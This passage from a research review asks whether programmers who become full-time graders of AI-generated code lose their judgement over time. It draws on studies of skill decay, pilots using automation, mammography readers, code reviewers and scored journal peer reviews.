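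The figure for more than a year, given as 1.27 in the paper's table, is based on only three results covering 275 people. The losses also don't grow steadily with time. People tested within a week of training had lost about 1.0 on average, those tested after one to three months had lost 0.65, and those tested after six months to a year had lost 1.03. The smaller loss at one to three months presumably reflects which tasks the researchers happened to use at each interval, since people don't get better at a task by neglecting it.

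The comparisons between kinds of task are more relevant to raters. People lost more on cognitive tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), and far more when the test measured accuracy (1.00) than when it measured speed (0.32). Grading code is a cognitive task that requires accuracy, so it belongs to the group with the larger loss in both comparisons. But the two comparisons aren't independent, because nearly all the cognitive tasks in the collection were measured by accuracy. The averages also combine intervals of every length.

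Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, analyzed a much larger dataset of 1,344 effects from 457 reports, treating time as continuous to estimate a monthly rate of loss. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. Long intervals are scarce even in this larger literature. In the main analysis of Tatel's dissertation, which uses an almost identical set of studies, 44 percent of the 493 intervals were shorter than a week and only 14 intervals were longer than a year. The length of the interval accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in accuracy loss between studies, so differences in the task, the training and the people may explain much of the rest.

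A third meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered only research relevant to workplace training. It pooled 111 effects from 35 manuscripts and found an average loss of 0.38, less than half of Arthur and colleagues' overall figure of 0.95. For intervals longer than a day, average losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 and showed no clear linear relation to time.

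Much of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tasks. Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis by Arthur and colleagues with the same formulas and studies from the same era, but included only skills that involve movement. People tested for accuracy within a week had then lost 0.13, compared with 1.01 in the original analysis. The steep early loss in the older figures is therefore probably due in large part to tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which Tatel left out. Tatel also searched different databases, so the comparison isn't perfect. The workplace review used fewer artificial laboratory tasks but, as Tatel points out, had no interval longer than 180 days, so a trend over years would be hard to see. Its regression analysis did link longer intervals to greater loss, so the three reviews agree more about the direction of the effect than about its size.

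None of these papers establishes how fast a rater's skill would fade. Tatel and Ackerman have the most data and the most precise rate, but they studied skills with a motor component, such as inserting a breathing tube or throwing a ball, and rating requires no physical skill beyond typing. The workplace review covers work closer to rating. It found that people lost most on tasks with moderate mental demands and little physical effort. Reading somebody else's code fits that description, so the review's average may understate how much raters would lose.

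### A year away from the work

Suppose all the same that the monthly rate applied to the programmer who left a software job to grade code. In Tatel's model, the loss of accuracy in standard deviations is roughly

$$\text{loss} \approx 0.25 + 0.08 \times \text{months without practice}$$

where 0.25 is the loss the model assigns to the very start of the break. After 12 months this comes to about 1.2 (1.18 with Tatel's unrounded figures). A programmer who was exactly average among their colleagues on leaving would, a year later, rank below about 88 percent of those colleagues as they were then.

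How many extra bugs the programmer would miss depends on how much working programmers already differ. If they catch 80 out of 100 faulty programs on average, with a standard deviation of 5 programs, a loss of 1.18 standard deviations would leave the average programmer catching about 74. With a standard deviation of 15, the average programmer would catch about 62. A data company could consider the first loss tolerable and the second a disaster, but it can't tell from the meta-analyses which to expect.

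The calculation also gives absurd results over longer periods. If half the training gain is gone after 6.5 months, the same line puts the average trainee back at their starting level after about 16 months. That may be true of a student who spent one afternoon learning to stitch a wound, but a programmer with ten years' experience doesn't lose all their skill after 16 months away.

The reason is that most of these studies trained people on something new, often for a few hours, and then measured how much they forgot. Earlier reviewers thought retention depended most on overlearning, meaning practice that continues after a person can already do the task. Arthur and colleagues couldn't test this properly because 83 percent of their results came with no information about overlearning. But years of professional work involve a great deal of overlearning, which should slow the loss.

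Two of Tatel's comparisons also suggest that the average rate is too pessimistic for raters. People lost accuracy more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, by 0.11 standard deviations a month. When they had occasional chances to perform the task during the break, the monthly loss of accuracy was smaller by 0.06, which is most of the average rate, though Tatel found no clear benefit for speed. This second finding does not establish that a little coding would keep raters accurate, because it compares different studies and nobody assigned people at random to practise or not. The tasks that people got to perform now and then may have been easier to remember anyway.

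In one result that points the other way, Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 2.07 when the test after the break took place in different conditions from the original training, against 0.94 when the conditions matched. Only four results had different conditions, so the exact size of the loss is unreliable. But raters' conditions change all the time. The programmer learned to find bugs in colleagues' code and now looks for them in a model's code, and each new model makes different mistakes.

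Raters differ from the people in these studies most in what they do during the break. Arthur and colleagues excluded any study in which people rehearsed the task, even mentally, because they counted that as practice. The programmer who grades code reads programs for hours a day. Treating those three years as a period of disuse assumes that grading does nothing to maintain the skill, and Bainbridge's followers would disagree with Collins's about that assumption.

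### Watching others play

Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007) describe an experiment that tested something fairly close to this in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, a report for the US Air Force. They taught 192 people, mostly university students, a naval warfare game that the US Naval Academy used in training. Players directed ships, aircraft and submarines. They earned points for reaching their goals and sinking enemies, and lost points when friendly or neutral forces suffered losses, so scores could be far below zero. The maximum was 100.

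The trainees had about 17 hours of sessions, ten before an eight-week break and seven after it. Their average score rose from about −90 on the first attempt to about 18 at the end of the initial training. Nobody played during the break. The researchers required 60 trainees to come to the laboratory each week and watch a video of about ten minutes. Each video showed an example of bad play, explained what was wrong with it, and then showed good play, so viewers saw both the actions and their consequences. Another 76 trainees could choose to watch the same videos online, with cash bonuses for the two best scores after the break, and 22 of them did. The other 56 trainees had no access to the videos, so 110 people in total watched none.

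After eight weeks everyone played the last mission again. The average score had fallen from 17.6 to 13.3 among trainees required to watch the videos, and from 16.7 to 15.6 among those who had watched none. The differences between the groups were small enough to be chance, so the videos hadn't measurably reduced the loss. But scores across all 192 trainees had dropped by less than three points, or about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is too little forgetting to show whether watching prevents it.

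The trainees then played a mission that none of them had seen, with unfamiliar equipment and two attacks at once. The viewers did better by 0.38 standard deviations overall. Those who had to watch scored −10.3 on average and the volunteers −11.4, against −16.7 for the rest. When everyone repeated that mission at the end of the retraining, the viewers' advantage was 0.44 standard deviations. The viewers seem to have learned something from the videos about how the game worked that they could apply to a new situation, even though it made no difference on a mission they already knew.

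Some of that advantage may reflect who chose to watch. The 22 volunteers were more confident in their ability and keener to learn than the 54 people who ignored the videos, whom the researchers put in the comparison group. This difference can't easily explain the whole result, because people who had to watch did at least as well as the volunteers. Arthur, Day and colleagues thought the mix of bad and good examples might have helped, but they couldn't test this because no group saw only good play.

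People who had only watched and listened for eight weeks handled a new problem better than people who had done nothing, which is encouraging for the view that judging is a skill of its own. A rater who has seen many mishandled date formats might likewise be better prepared for a new one. If watching helps people play, it might well help them even more to judge how others play, since judging is closer to watching than playing is.

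But a narrator in the videos told viewers which play was bad and why, and then viewers saw what should have happened. A programmer grading code usually has to work these things out alone. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving raters short, regular lessons built around explained mistakes than for having them only grade. It also followed people for just eight weeks after ten hours of training, so the results could be quite different for someone who grades for three years after programming for ten.

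In the same report, half of the trainees had spread their first ten sessions over two weeks, and the other half had completed them in one. The first group lost about one point over the break, and the second lost between four and five. If spreading practice over one extra week can make that much difference, people who practised throughout a career may retain much of their skill.

### Pilots who watch the autopilot

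Studying airline pilots avoids the problem of inexperience, and they now spend much of their time supervising a machine. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. All of the pilots said they had trained thoroughly in flying by hand without the usual aids, but only two still practised it even sometimes.

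The pilots mostly kept their hand-flying skills. With the autopilot off during the arrival, they left their assigned course once in 96 chances. They missed more of their assigned speeds than with the autopilot on, though the difference could have been chance. They struggled more in the busiest part of the flight, when they had to break off a landing and climb away. There, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

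The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. The researchers asked them to navigate with radio beacons instead of the flight computer, so they had to keep track of their own position and work out what came next. None of them practised this any more. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune in a beacon, but the pilots missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. Their altitude errors while hand-flying the arrival averaged less than 1,000 feet. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work", and that the worrying problems appeared there.

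The pattern matches an older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to picture the aircraft's position deteriorated. US rules on how long a pilot may go without practice reflect the same distinction. For a programmer, the equivalent of controlling the aircraft is perhaps writing a loop without looking up the syntax. A rater can do without that skill but needs something closer to the pilot's mental picture, such as a sense of what a function will do when the file is empty or the clocks change.

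Casner and colleagues also included a test that is closer to grading than anything else in this literature. They secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of faulty instruments, then made a heading indicator, an altimeter and finally every airspeed reading go wrong. The pilots had to notice each fault themselves and confirm it by checking one instrument against another. This was among the tasks where they had more frequent and more serious problems. The result shows that very experienced people can be poor at spotting faults after years of having a machine do it for them.

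The study doesn't show that the pilots had once been better, because the researchers tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of pilots who still practised the old methods. Pilots also normally have a warning system and rarely see a failed instrument, while a rater's job is to look for failures. The comparison therefore fits a rater who relies on an AI critic better than one who grades unaided.

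Attention seems to matter as well. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time when the autopilot was flying, compared with 7 percent when they flew entirely by hand. How often their minds wandered under automation was related to their performance on the cognitive tasks. With only 16 pilots, it's hard to tell whether mind-wandering had weakened their skills or whether weaker navigators were more prone to it. If mind-wandering does weaken skills, grading should do more to maintain a person's skills than watching an autopilot, because a rater has to judge every item. But a tired rater who clicks through a queue without paying attention may benefit no more than the pilots did.

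### Feeling able to do it

Watching can also make people think they have learned something when they haven't. In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) asked about 1,000 people online to imagine pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes and to rate their chances of succeeding at the first attempt on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had watched a video of the trick 20 times gave themselves 3.9, compared with 3.1 for those who had watched it once. In further experiments on throwing darts, moonwalking and playing an online game, people again expected repeated watching to help, but it didn't improve their performance.

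Kardas and O'Brien argue that viewers learn the steps but not what it feels like to carry them out. In their last experiment, people who watched juggling became more modest about how much they had improved after simply holding the pins.

If raters respond the same way, a programmer who spends three years reading fluent code may feel as capable as ever and become less inclined to look things up. A company that asked its raters whether they still knew their field would then get overconfident answers. But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because grading code involves reading. In the tablecloth experiment, people who read instructions for the trick for a minute were barely more confident than those who read them for five seconds (3.1 against 3.0). The participants in these experiments were also mostly beginners at physical stunts, whereas a former programmer knows what it feels like to write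 a program that doesn't work.

A follow-up poster by Wald (2020) reported that people who had watched a successful performance 20 times judged someone else's failed attempt more harshly than people who had watched it once. In one experiment, they decided how much of a ten-cent bonus the performer deserved. Trying the skill themselves made the judges less harsh. Because the finding covers only failed attempts, it shows a change in strictness but not whether repeated watching affected people's ability to tell a good performance from a bad one. It does suggest a reason to have raters attempt the task occasionally, even if they still spot mistakes as well as before.

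### Losing the doing and losing the eye

Apart from the evidence on faulty instruments and Wald's judges, everything above measures how well people do a task after a break, which is weak evidence of whether they can still judge it. The meta-analyses are least informative about the skills raters need. Tatel left out recognition tests, in which people pick out a right answer, and visual search, in which they find a target, because neither requires a skilled movement. Arthur and colleagues wrote that perceptual skills, which include telling things apart and sorting them into kinds, were not a main concern of theirs, and suggested a review of how long those skills last.

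Their collection contains one relevant comparison. The average loss was 0.85 on tests that asked people to recognise the right answer and 0.96 on tests that asked them to recall it. If the ability to judge lasted much better than the ability to do, we might expect a bigger difference. But people taking a recognition test usually know that the right answer is in front of them, while a rater looking at a plausible program doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. If the fault is an omission, the rater has to recall what should have been there.

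Researchers would have to test former programmers on both writing code and finding faults in other people's code to separate the loss of skill at the task from the loss of skill at judging it. None of the three meta-analyses includes that comparison. Radiologists who read mammograms are a closer case, because their job is to judge images and researchers can check their judgments against which patients turned out to have cancer.

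## Whether people who still do the work judge it better

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer read breast X-rays from women who mostly have no symptoms, and decide whether to recall each woman for more tests. In the United States, some radiologists leave most of those tests to colleagues, while others do many themselves. The tests involve reading more X-rays of the suspicious area, sometimes with an ultrasound scan, and deciding whether the woman needs a biopsy.

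Radiologists call this follow-up a diagnostic work-up, and in mammography it is the nearest thing to performing the task. It isn't a close match, because a work-up still consists largely of reading images. It is more like running and debugging someone else's program than writing one. But a radiologist who does the work-up has to determine what a shadow is, while one who only screens can just flag it. If judgement fades without that kind of involvement, the radiologists who do the fewest work-ups should be the worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

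### More cancers and more false alarms

Buist, Anderson, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance*, matched cancer registries with 651,671 screening mammograms that 96 US radiologists read between 2002 and 2006. A recall counted as a hit if the woman had a cancer diagnosis within a year and before her next screening, and as a false alarm if she didn't. The researchers also counted how many of their own recalls each radiologist worked up in a year, and compared that number with the radiologist's screening results the next year.

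| Own recalls worked up in a year | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Women recalled per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 81.1% | 6.7% | 2.38 | 17.4 |
| 26 to 50 | 84.6% | 8.6% | 2.39 | 21.3 |
| More than 50 | 87.0% | 10.3% | 2.39 | 24.6 |

On these averages, radiologists who did more work-ups were no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, as measured by d′, which is calculated from the two rates beside it. They let fewer images pass as normal, so they caught more cancers but also recalled more healthy women. The group that did the most work-ups caught about six more of every 100 cancers than the group that did the fewest, and recalled 36 more of every 1,000 healthy women. Only about five women in 1,000 had cancer, so each extra cancer caught came with roughly 130 extra recalls of healthy women.

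The averages aren't precise enough to rule out a modest benefit. Given the paper's margins of error, the true difference in d′ between the top and bottom groups could be about 0.2. If the programmer who rejected 80 of 100 faulty programs and 10 of 100 sound ones lost 0.2, they would reject about 74 of the faulty ones, a drop that a data company would want to know about.

Even the difference in strictness may have nothing to do with what radiologists learn from work-ups. A radiologist who reads 1,500 screening mammograms a year has 105 recalls to follow up at a 7 percent recall rate and 150 at 10 percent. Cautious radiologists will therefore tend to be in the group with the most follow-ups because they recall more women. Using the next year's screening results doesn't remove the problem, since someone who is cautious one year is probably cautious the next.

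The number of cancers found per 1,000 screens rose by 45 percent, from 3.1 in the least busy group to 4.5 in the busiest, while the hit rate rose by only about 7 percent. The rest of the increase must come from the higher share of women in the busiest group who had a cancer diagnosis, even though the women in each group were similar in age and family history. Perhaps the busiest group's clinics attracted women at higher risk. Or perhaps radiologists who recall more women also find slow-growing cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden for more than a year, in which case the registries would have counted the same women as healthy if a radiologist who recalled fewer had sent them home. Non-invasive cancers made up about a quarter of those found in every group, which counts somewhat against this second explanation. The problem is worse for data companies, because they may learn about a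 bug in a model's code only if a rater notices it.

Buist and colleagues are more hopeful about their results. They point out that a reader with room to improve can raise their hit rate without causing more false alarms, and they suggest that extra feedback could reduce false alarms. They recommend that radiologists work up at least 50 of their own recalls a year, but acknowledge that they didn't test the effect of changing anyone's workload.

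### Reading more mammograms

The same researchers had already compared radiologists by how many mammograms they read in a year and what share of those were for screening. According to Buist and colleagues' summary of the earlier results, radiologists who read more mammograms had fewer false alarms and caught a similar share of cancers, so they seemed better at telling which mammograms showed cancer. Those whose reading included a larger share of screening caught fewer cancers but also raised fewer false alarms, which again looks like a difference in strictness.

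In a press release about the 2011 study, *Time to raise how many mammograms radiologists must read?* (2011), Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute announced that radiologists who read more mammograms and spend some time on diagnostic ones are better at identifying which suspicious lesions are cancer. This is fair about reading more mammograms but overstates the benefit of diagnostic work. The radiologists who read the most mammograms discriminated best, while those with more diagnostic work were mainly stricter. Taken at face value, the study is more encouraging for people who only judge than for those who think they need to do the work as well.

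Not all studies find that radiologists who read more mammograms judge them better, though. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (Molins, Macià and colleagues, 2008) describes a decade of disagreement, in which some research teams found that high-volume readers did better and others found that volume hardly mattered. In *Cross-Atlantic differences in reading the same breast screening cases*, Chen, Gale and colleagues (2011) gave 40 difficult cases to 16 experienced American radiologists. Those who read fewer than 5,000 cases a year did about as well as those who read more, but with so few readers and cases, the study could have detected only a large difference.

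Some evidence also suggests that reading screening mammograms does little to improve diagnostic work. Haneuse, Buist and colleagues (2012), in *Mammographic interpretive volume and diagnostic mammogram interpretation performance in community practice*, studied 117,136 diagnostic mammograms read by 107 radiologists. A radiologist's chance of catching a cancer on these images rose with the number of diagnostic mammograms read each year, up to about 1,000. Beyond that it levelled off or, for women who had come in with a breast problem, fell. The number of screening mammograms a radiologist read was not consistently related to diagnostic accuracy. Diagnostic work is more involved than screening, so grading many short programs might likewise do little to prepare a rater to judge a whole software project.

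Haneuse and colleagues also link diagnostic reading to the threshold at which radiologists call an image abnormal. False alarms became more likely as the diagnostic share of a radiologist's reading rose to 20 percent, and less likely beyond that. This is another reason why a higher hit rate among people who do diagnostic work doesn't prove that they are better at telling abnormal images from normal ones.

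### Twenty-eight radiologists and the same 200 images

All these studies except Chen and colleagues' used mammograms from ordinary practice, so each radiologist saw different women. Molins and colleagues avoided this problem by giving 28 radiologists in Spain the same 200 mammograms. Thirty of the women had cancer. Around 60 others were healthy women whom the screening programme had recalled unnecessarily, so many images looked worse than they were. The radiologists knew that the set contained more cancers than usual, but not how many.

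Twenty-one of the radiologists read mammograms routinely, and the other seven read them rarely or were still in training. Both groups caught about the same share of the cancers, 85 percent for the routine readers and 84 percent for the others, but the routine readers correctly cleared 66 percent of the healthy women and the others only 56 percent. The routine readers were therefore better at telling women with cancer from healthy women, with a d′ of 1.44 compared with 1.17 for the others. If the programmer's d′ fell by the same amount with no change in false alarms, the programmer would catch about 72 of 100 faulty programs instead of 80.

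That is the clearest difference in ability in any of these mammography studies, but the seven lacked practice at reading mammograms, which is practice at judging. Both sides of the dispute would expect people who rarely judge to judge worse. The result also can't show decay, because the trainees in the group were still learning the skill. It suggests that a programmer who stopped grading for a few years would come back worse at it, but it provides little evidence about one who grades every day and never codes.

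Among the 21 routine readers, Molins and colleagues found further trade-offs between catching cancers and avoiding false alarms. Those who spent over a quarter of their working day on breast imaging caught more cancers than the rest (86 percent against 78) but cleared fewer of the healthy women (65 percent against 70). Readers over 45 caught fewer cancers than younger ones (81 percent against 90) but cleared more of the healthy women (68 percent against 58). Much of the difference between the age groups was in how readily they recalled women, so a clinic that tracked only missed cancers might wrongly conclude that its older radiologists had become less skilled. Having read mammograms for more than ten years made no clear difference to either measure.

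### Practice, feedback and the choice of people

Suppose radiologists who do work-ups are somewhat better at screening than the averages suggest. The work-ups might help by giving them practice, or by giving them feedback, because a radiologist who follows up a recall finds out whether it was right. Or the work-ups might not help at all, and better or more interested radiologists might simply do more of them. A company should have its raters write code if practice is what matters, but if feedback is what matters, it should tell them which bugs they missed instead.

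Buist and colleagues favour feedback as the explanation, and their data allow a rough check. They counted each radiologist's work-ups of their own recalls and of anyone's recalls. Working up a colleague's recall gives the same practice, but the radiologist learns whether the colleague was right. After adjustment for the women's ages and the time since their last mammogram, radiologists who worked up more of their own recalls had a higher hit rate. The link between hit rate and work-ups of anyone's recalls was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

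This is limited evidence, because the two comparisons were nearly identical before adjustment. The hit rate rose from 80.8 to 86.5 percent with more work-ups of any kind, and from 81.1 to 87.0 percent with more work-ups of a radiologist's own recalls. The counts also overlap, because most work-ups of a radiologist's own recalls are included in both. False alarms rose along with hits in both comparisons, so discrimination may not have improved.

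Molins and colleagues also asked the routine readers whether their team followed up every woman they recalled. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, readers who got this feedback had 37 percent higher odds of correctly clearing a healthy woman, and the two groups caught cancers about equally often. But only three of the 21 readers went without feedback, so the estimate depends heavily on them, and before adjustment the groups cleared 66 and 64 percent of healthy women. The study also provides little evidence about contact with other practitioners, which Collins and Evans think keeps judgement sound, because all but four of the routine readers regularly consulted colleagues. After adjustment, those who consulted did no better.

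It is harder to rule out that different kinds of radiologists choose to do work-ups. In Buist and colleagues' study, none of the 36 radiologists with the fewest work-ups of their own recalls had completed specialist training in breast imaging, compared with five of the 37 with the most. A third of the first group read fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year, compared with only two people in the second. The researchers adjusted for differences between the women, but not for the radiologists' specialist training, because there were too few specialists to examine separately. Among radiologists who read similar numbers of mammograms, those with fewer work-ups still had fewer hits and fewer false alarms. Volume is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but an interest in breast cancer could lead someone both to seek out work-ups and to recall more women.

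One way around this is to compare radiologists with themselves. Halladay, Yankaskas and colleagues did so in *Positive predictive value of mammography* (2010), using 6,391 follow-up examinations after which a radiologist had recommended a biopsy. The same radiologist had read the original screening images in 2,335 of them, and a colleague had read them in the other 4,056. If knowing a case from the start improved a radiologist's judgement of it, biopsies should have found cancer more often in the first group, but the rate did not differ between the two.

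This comparison is useful because the radiologist's talent and training are the same on both sides. It shows that following a woman from screening to biopsy didn't help with the biopsy decision for that woman. The question about raters is broader, and the comparison doesn't show whether years of doing work-ups change how well a radiologist reads screening images. It also includes only women for whom someone recommended a biopsy, so it can't reveal cancers that radiologists missed.

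Apart from that study, the mammography research compares different people over the same few years. Nobody took radiologists who did work-ups, assigned half of them to stop, and tested both halves later. Buist and colleagues mention that radiologists could review the work-ups that colleagues had done on some of their recalls. Radiologists who did this would make a good third group in such an experiment, because they would get the feedback without the practice. The equivalent for raters would be seeing what another programmer found when debugging code they had approved.

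### Having written a file and having reviewed it

Code review is closer to what the programmer in our example does all day. Before a change goes into a product, one or more colleagues read it and comment on it, and the author revises the code or explains why it should stay as it is. Software companies record who wrote and who reviewed every file, so researchers can compare reviewers who have worked on a file with reviewers who have only read it. If judging is a skill that people keep up by judging, experience writing code should add little to what reviewers gain from experience reviewing it.

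Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, made this comparison at Microsoft with about 1.5 million review comments from five projects, including Bing and Office. They first asked seven developers to rate comments on their own code, then rated 844 more comments themselves and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier labels comments as useful or not based mainly on whether the code's author later changed code within a line of the comment and how the discussion ended. When five developers labeled 125 comments, they agreed with about 87 percent of the classifier's "useful" labels.

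Having reviewed a file before made much more difference than having changed it. Between 65 and 71 percent of comments were useful when the reviewer had reviewed the file at least once, compared with 32 to 37 percent when the reviewer was new to it. The share rose until about the fifth review and then settled between 70 and 80 percent. Having changed the file raised the share of useful comments by 11 percentage points at Bing and 8 at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but by only one point at Exchange, the email server. Reviewers who had changed a file ten times were no more useful than those who had changed it once.

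Earlier reviewing complicates this apparently strong support for the idea that judging maintains itself. Bosu and colleagues suspect that most people who had changed a file had already reviewed it, because many teams let newcomers review code before they may edit it. Many of the reviewers who hadn't changed a file must also have reviewed it before, which would explain why 60 to 67 percent of their comments were useful. The small gain from writing is therefore roughly what writing adds for people who mostly know the file already. That is the comparison we want, but people who had changed a file had probably also reviewed it more often, so some of the gain may not come from writing.

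The large gain from reviewing also has an ordinary explanation, which is that people who see a file for the first time ask how it works. The developers the researchers interviewed didn't count such questions as useful, because the answers helped the reviewer but didn't change the code. A reviewer who asks two questions and finds one bug scores 33 percent, even if there was only one bug to find. The share of useful comments also doesn't count bugs that nobody commented on, so a reviewer who mentions only obvious faults can score very well.

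Reviewers who reread a file learn why one function calls another and which odd-looking lines are intentional. A rater who grades a model's answers to unrelated requests gains little of this familiarity, since each request brings new code. The reviewers at Microsoft were also developers. Those who had never touched a particular file were most likely still writing code elsewhere, so the study can't show how well people review after they stop writing code altogether.

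The same limit applies to Bosu and colleagues' finding about length of service. In four of the five projects, the share of new employees' comments that were useful rose from about 60 percent to between 66 and 70 percent over their first year, then stayed fairly level. It's mildly reassuring that reviewers didn't get worse over the years, but they were also programming during that time.

Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison at another software company in *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018). They examined 1,116 comments and counted one as useful if the author then changed the code within ten lines of it. Reviewers who had previously changed the file wrote 46 percent of the useful comments and 49 percent of the others, the reverse of what the Microsoft study suggests. Reviewers who had reviewed the file before wrote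 87 percent of the useful comments and 85 percent of the others.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that both kinds of experience influence usefulness, but their statistical tests gave conflicting results and the differences are tiny. Useful comments differed from others by a twentieth of a standard deviation in the number of changes to the file that the commenter had previously reviewed. Neither kind of experience with a file seems to have predicted much about whether a comment would be useful. One reason may be that about 85 percent of comments came from people who already knew the file, which left few newcomers to compare them with.

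### Reviewers who write a lot of code and reviewers who write little

Familiarity with one file is a poor measure of whether someone is a practising programmer. Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, used a closer measure, which was how much code a reviewer had contributed to the whole project. They hand-sorted 2,500 comments from Nova, part of a large open-source project, into types such as missing input checks, logic errors and layout. In a survey, 160 developers rated examples of each type. Each useful comment got the average rating for its type, from 4.5 for a missing check to 2.7 for layout, and each useless comment got zero.

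Of the 15 characteristics the researchers compared, the reviewer's coding experience had the strongest link with useful comments. Neither having written much of the file nor having reviewed it often had a clear link. Among comments that either pointed out a functional bug or raised a problem that didn't exist, those from experienced coders were less likely to be mistaken.

This seems to favour people who still do the work, but Turzo and Bosu's model can't separate coding experience from reviewing experience. Reviewers who had written a lot of code had usually reviewed a lot as well, and the two counts were so closely correlated that the researchers could keep only one, coding experience, in the model. The advantage they attribute to it could therefore come partly or wholly from reviewing experience, so the result doesn't settle whether raters need to program.

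The effect is also small. A tenfold increase in coding experience was associated with a score about 0.13 points higher, on a scale where a good catch scores four points or more. All 15 characteristics accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation between comments. Turzo and Bosu explain that most review comments concern trivial matters such as documentation, which almost anyone can comment on usefully. Fewer than a fifth of the comments in their sample dealt with functional faults. If practice helps people notice subtle bugs, averaging over all comments would largely hide the effect.

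Studies of the bugs that reviewers missed come closer to measuring a hit rate. According to Turzo and Bosu, Kononenko and colleagues studied Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and found that fewer bugs were missed when the reviewer had more experience with the project. In *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (2016), Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues set out to credit people for reviewing a part of a program as well as for writing it. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) reports that the 2016 study found defects more likely in parts of a program whose reviewers had written and reviewed little of them.

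A reviewer with neither kind of experience is evidently a risk. But a rater who has graded for three years and never codes has one kind and lacks the other, so the finding doesn't show whether that rater would miss more bugs. Individual talent also matters. Turzo and Bosu cite research in which the best reviewers were up to ten times as efficient at finding defects as the worst, so a company that hired talented reviewers who never code could easily get better reviews than one that hired mediocre reviewers who code every day.

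The closest thing to judge-only raters in these studies is a group of code reviewers whom Turzo and Bosu found while looking into an unexpected result. Many reviewers had been with the project for years but had written very little code. Turzo and Bosu had expected reviewers who had been there longer to write more useful comments, but they found the opposite. With the amount of code a person had contributed held constant, each extra month since they first took part was associated with a score about 0.006 lower, or 0.36 lower over five years. That is a larger difference than the model's estimate for a hundredfold difference in coding experience.

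Unlike our programmer, these people may never have been regular contributors. Turzo and Bosu call them casual contributors, and someone who contributes to a project twice a year has little recent practice at writing or reviewing its code. Their comments could be weaker because they lost skill, never knew the project well, or didn't care much about it. A comparison of different people at one time can't separate these causes.

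Existing records could be used to test whether people review code better while they still write it. Turzo and Bosu collected 795,226 completed reviews, dated July 2011 to March 2022, from the wider open-source community that includes Nova. The reviewers probably include people who wrote code for years, stopped, and kept reviewing. Researchers could compare each person's comments before and after they stopped, alongside those of colleagues who kept writing code, and count the bugs each reviewer missed.

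## What happens to people who judge for years

The long-serving code reviewers Turzo and Bosu studied seemed to write less useful comments than newer ones, but nobody had tracked whether any of them had got worse. Finding out requires scoring the same judges' work repeatedly over time. A medical journal and several examination programmes have done this, some for more than a decade.

### Fourteen years of scored reviews

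*Annals of Emergency Medicine* sends manuscripts to outside experts, and an editor scores each of their reviews from 1 to 5, where 3 is acceptable and 5 would be hard to improve. Michael Callaham, the journal's editor-in-chief, and Charles McCulloch, a biostatistician, analysed nearly 15,000 of these scores, which 84 editors gave to about 1,500 reviewers between 1994 and 2008. *That Certain Age* (Davis, 2011) reports that scores fell over time for 92 percent of the reviewers and rose for 8 percent.

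Reviewers declined slowly, losing 0.04 points a year on average, and even the best lost 0.03. Earlier work had shown that half a point is enough to matter to an editor, and the average reviewer would have taken 12.5 years to lose that much. Retraction Watch quotes figures from the paper showing that the worst would have lost half a point in 3.2 years. Only 3 percent of those who declined would have lost that much within five years, and 22 percent of reviewers would have taken 20 years or more. The few who improved did so even more slowly. According to Science News' *Peer review*, Callaham told a conference in 2009 that it would take 25 years to notice the difference.

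If the programmer who grades code declined at the average rate, their score would fall by 0.12 points in three years, about a quarter of what an editor would notice. That is much slower than the loss of an unused skill. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, found that the average scores of reviewers at the same journal had a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a typical year's decline was roughly 0.06 standard deviations. At Tatel's rate, people who had stopped practising a newly learned skill lost about 1 standard deviation a year. The two scales measure different things, but the gap is too big for that to be the whole explanation.

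The study is good evidence that reviewers declined on average, but weaker evidence that 92 percent of them did. The reviewers wrote about ten reviews each, which is too few to establish one person's trend, so the statistical model estimates each trend partly from everyone else's. When the group as a whole is declining, a model like this will assign a small decline to most of the people it has little information about. In *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers* (Callaham 2007), the editor had described a less uniform pattern, in which good reviewers mostly stayed good for many years while a modest share deteriorated. A few had been reliable for years before their scores fell so far that the journal stopped using them.

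The journal's average score didn't fall, because new reviewers started with higher scores than the people they replaced. This supports the view that an organisation can cope with decline by recruiting. But a data company that watches only its overall average could miss a decline in most of its raters until it had trouble finding new ones.

### Why the scores might have fallen

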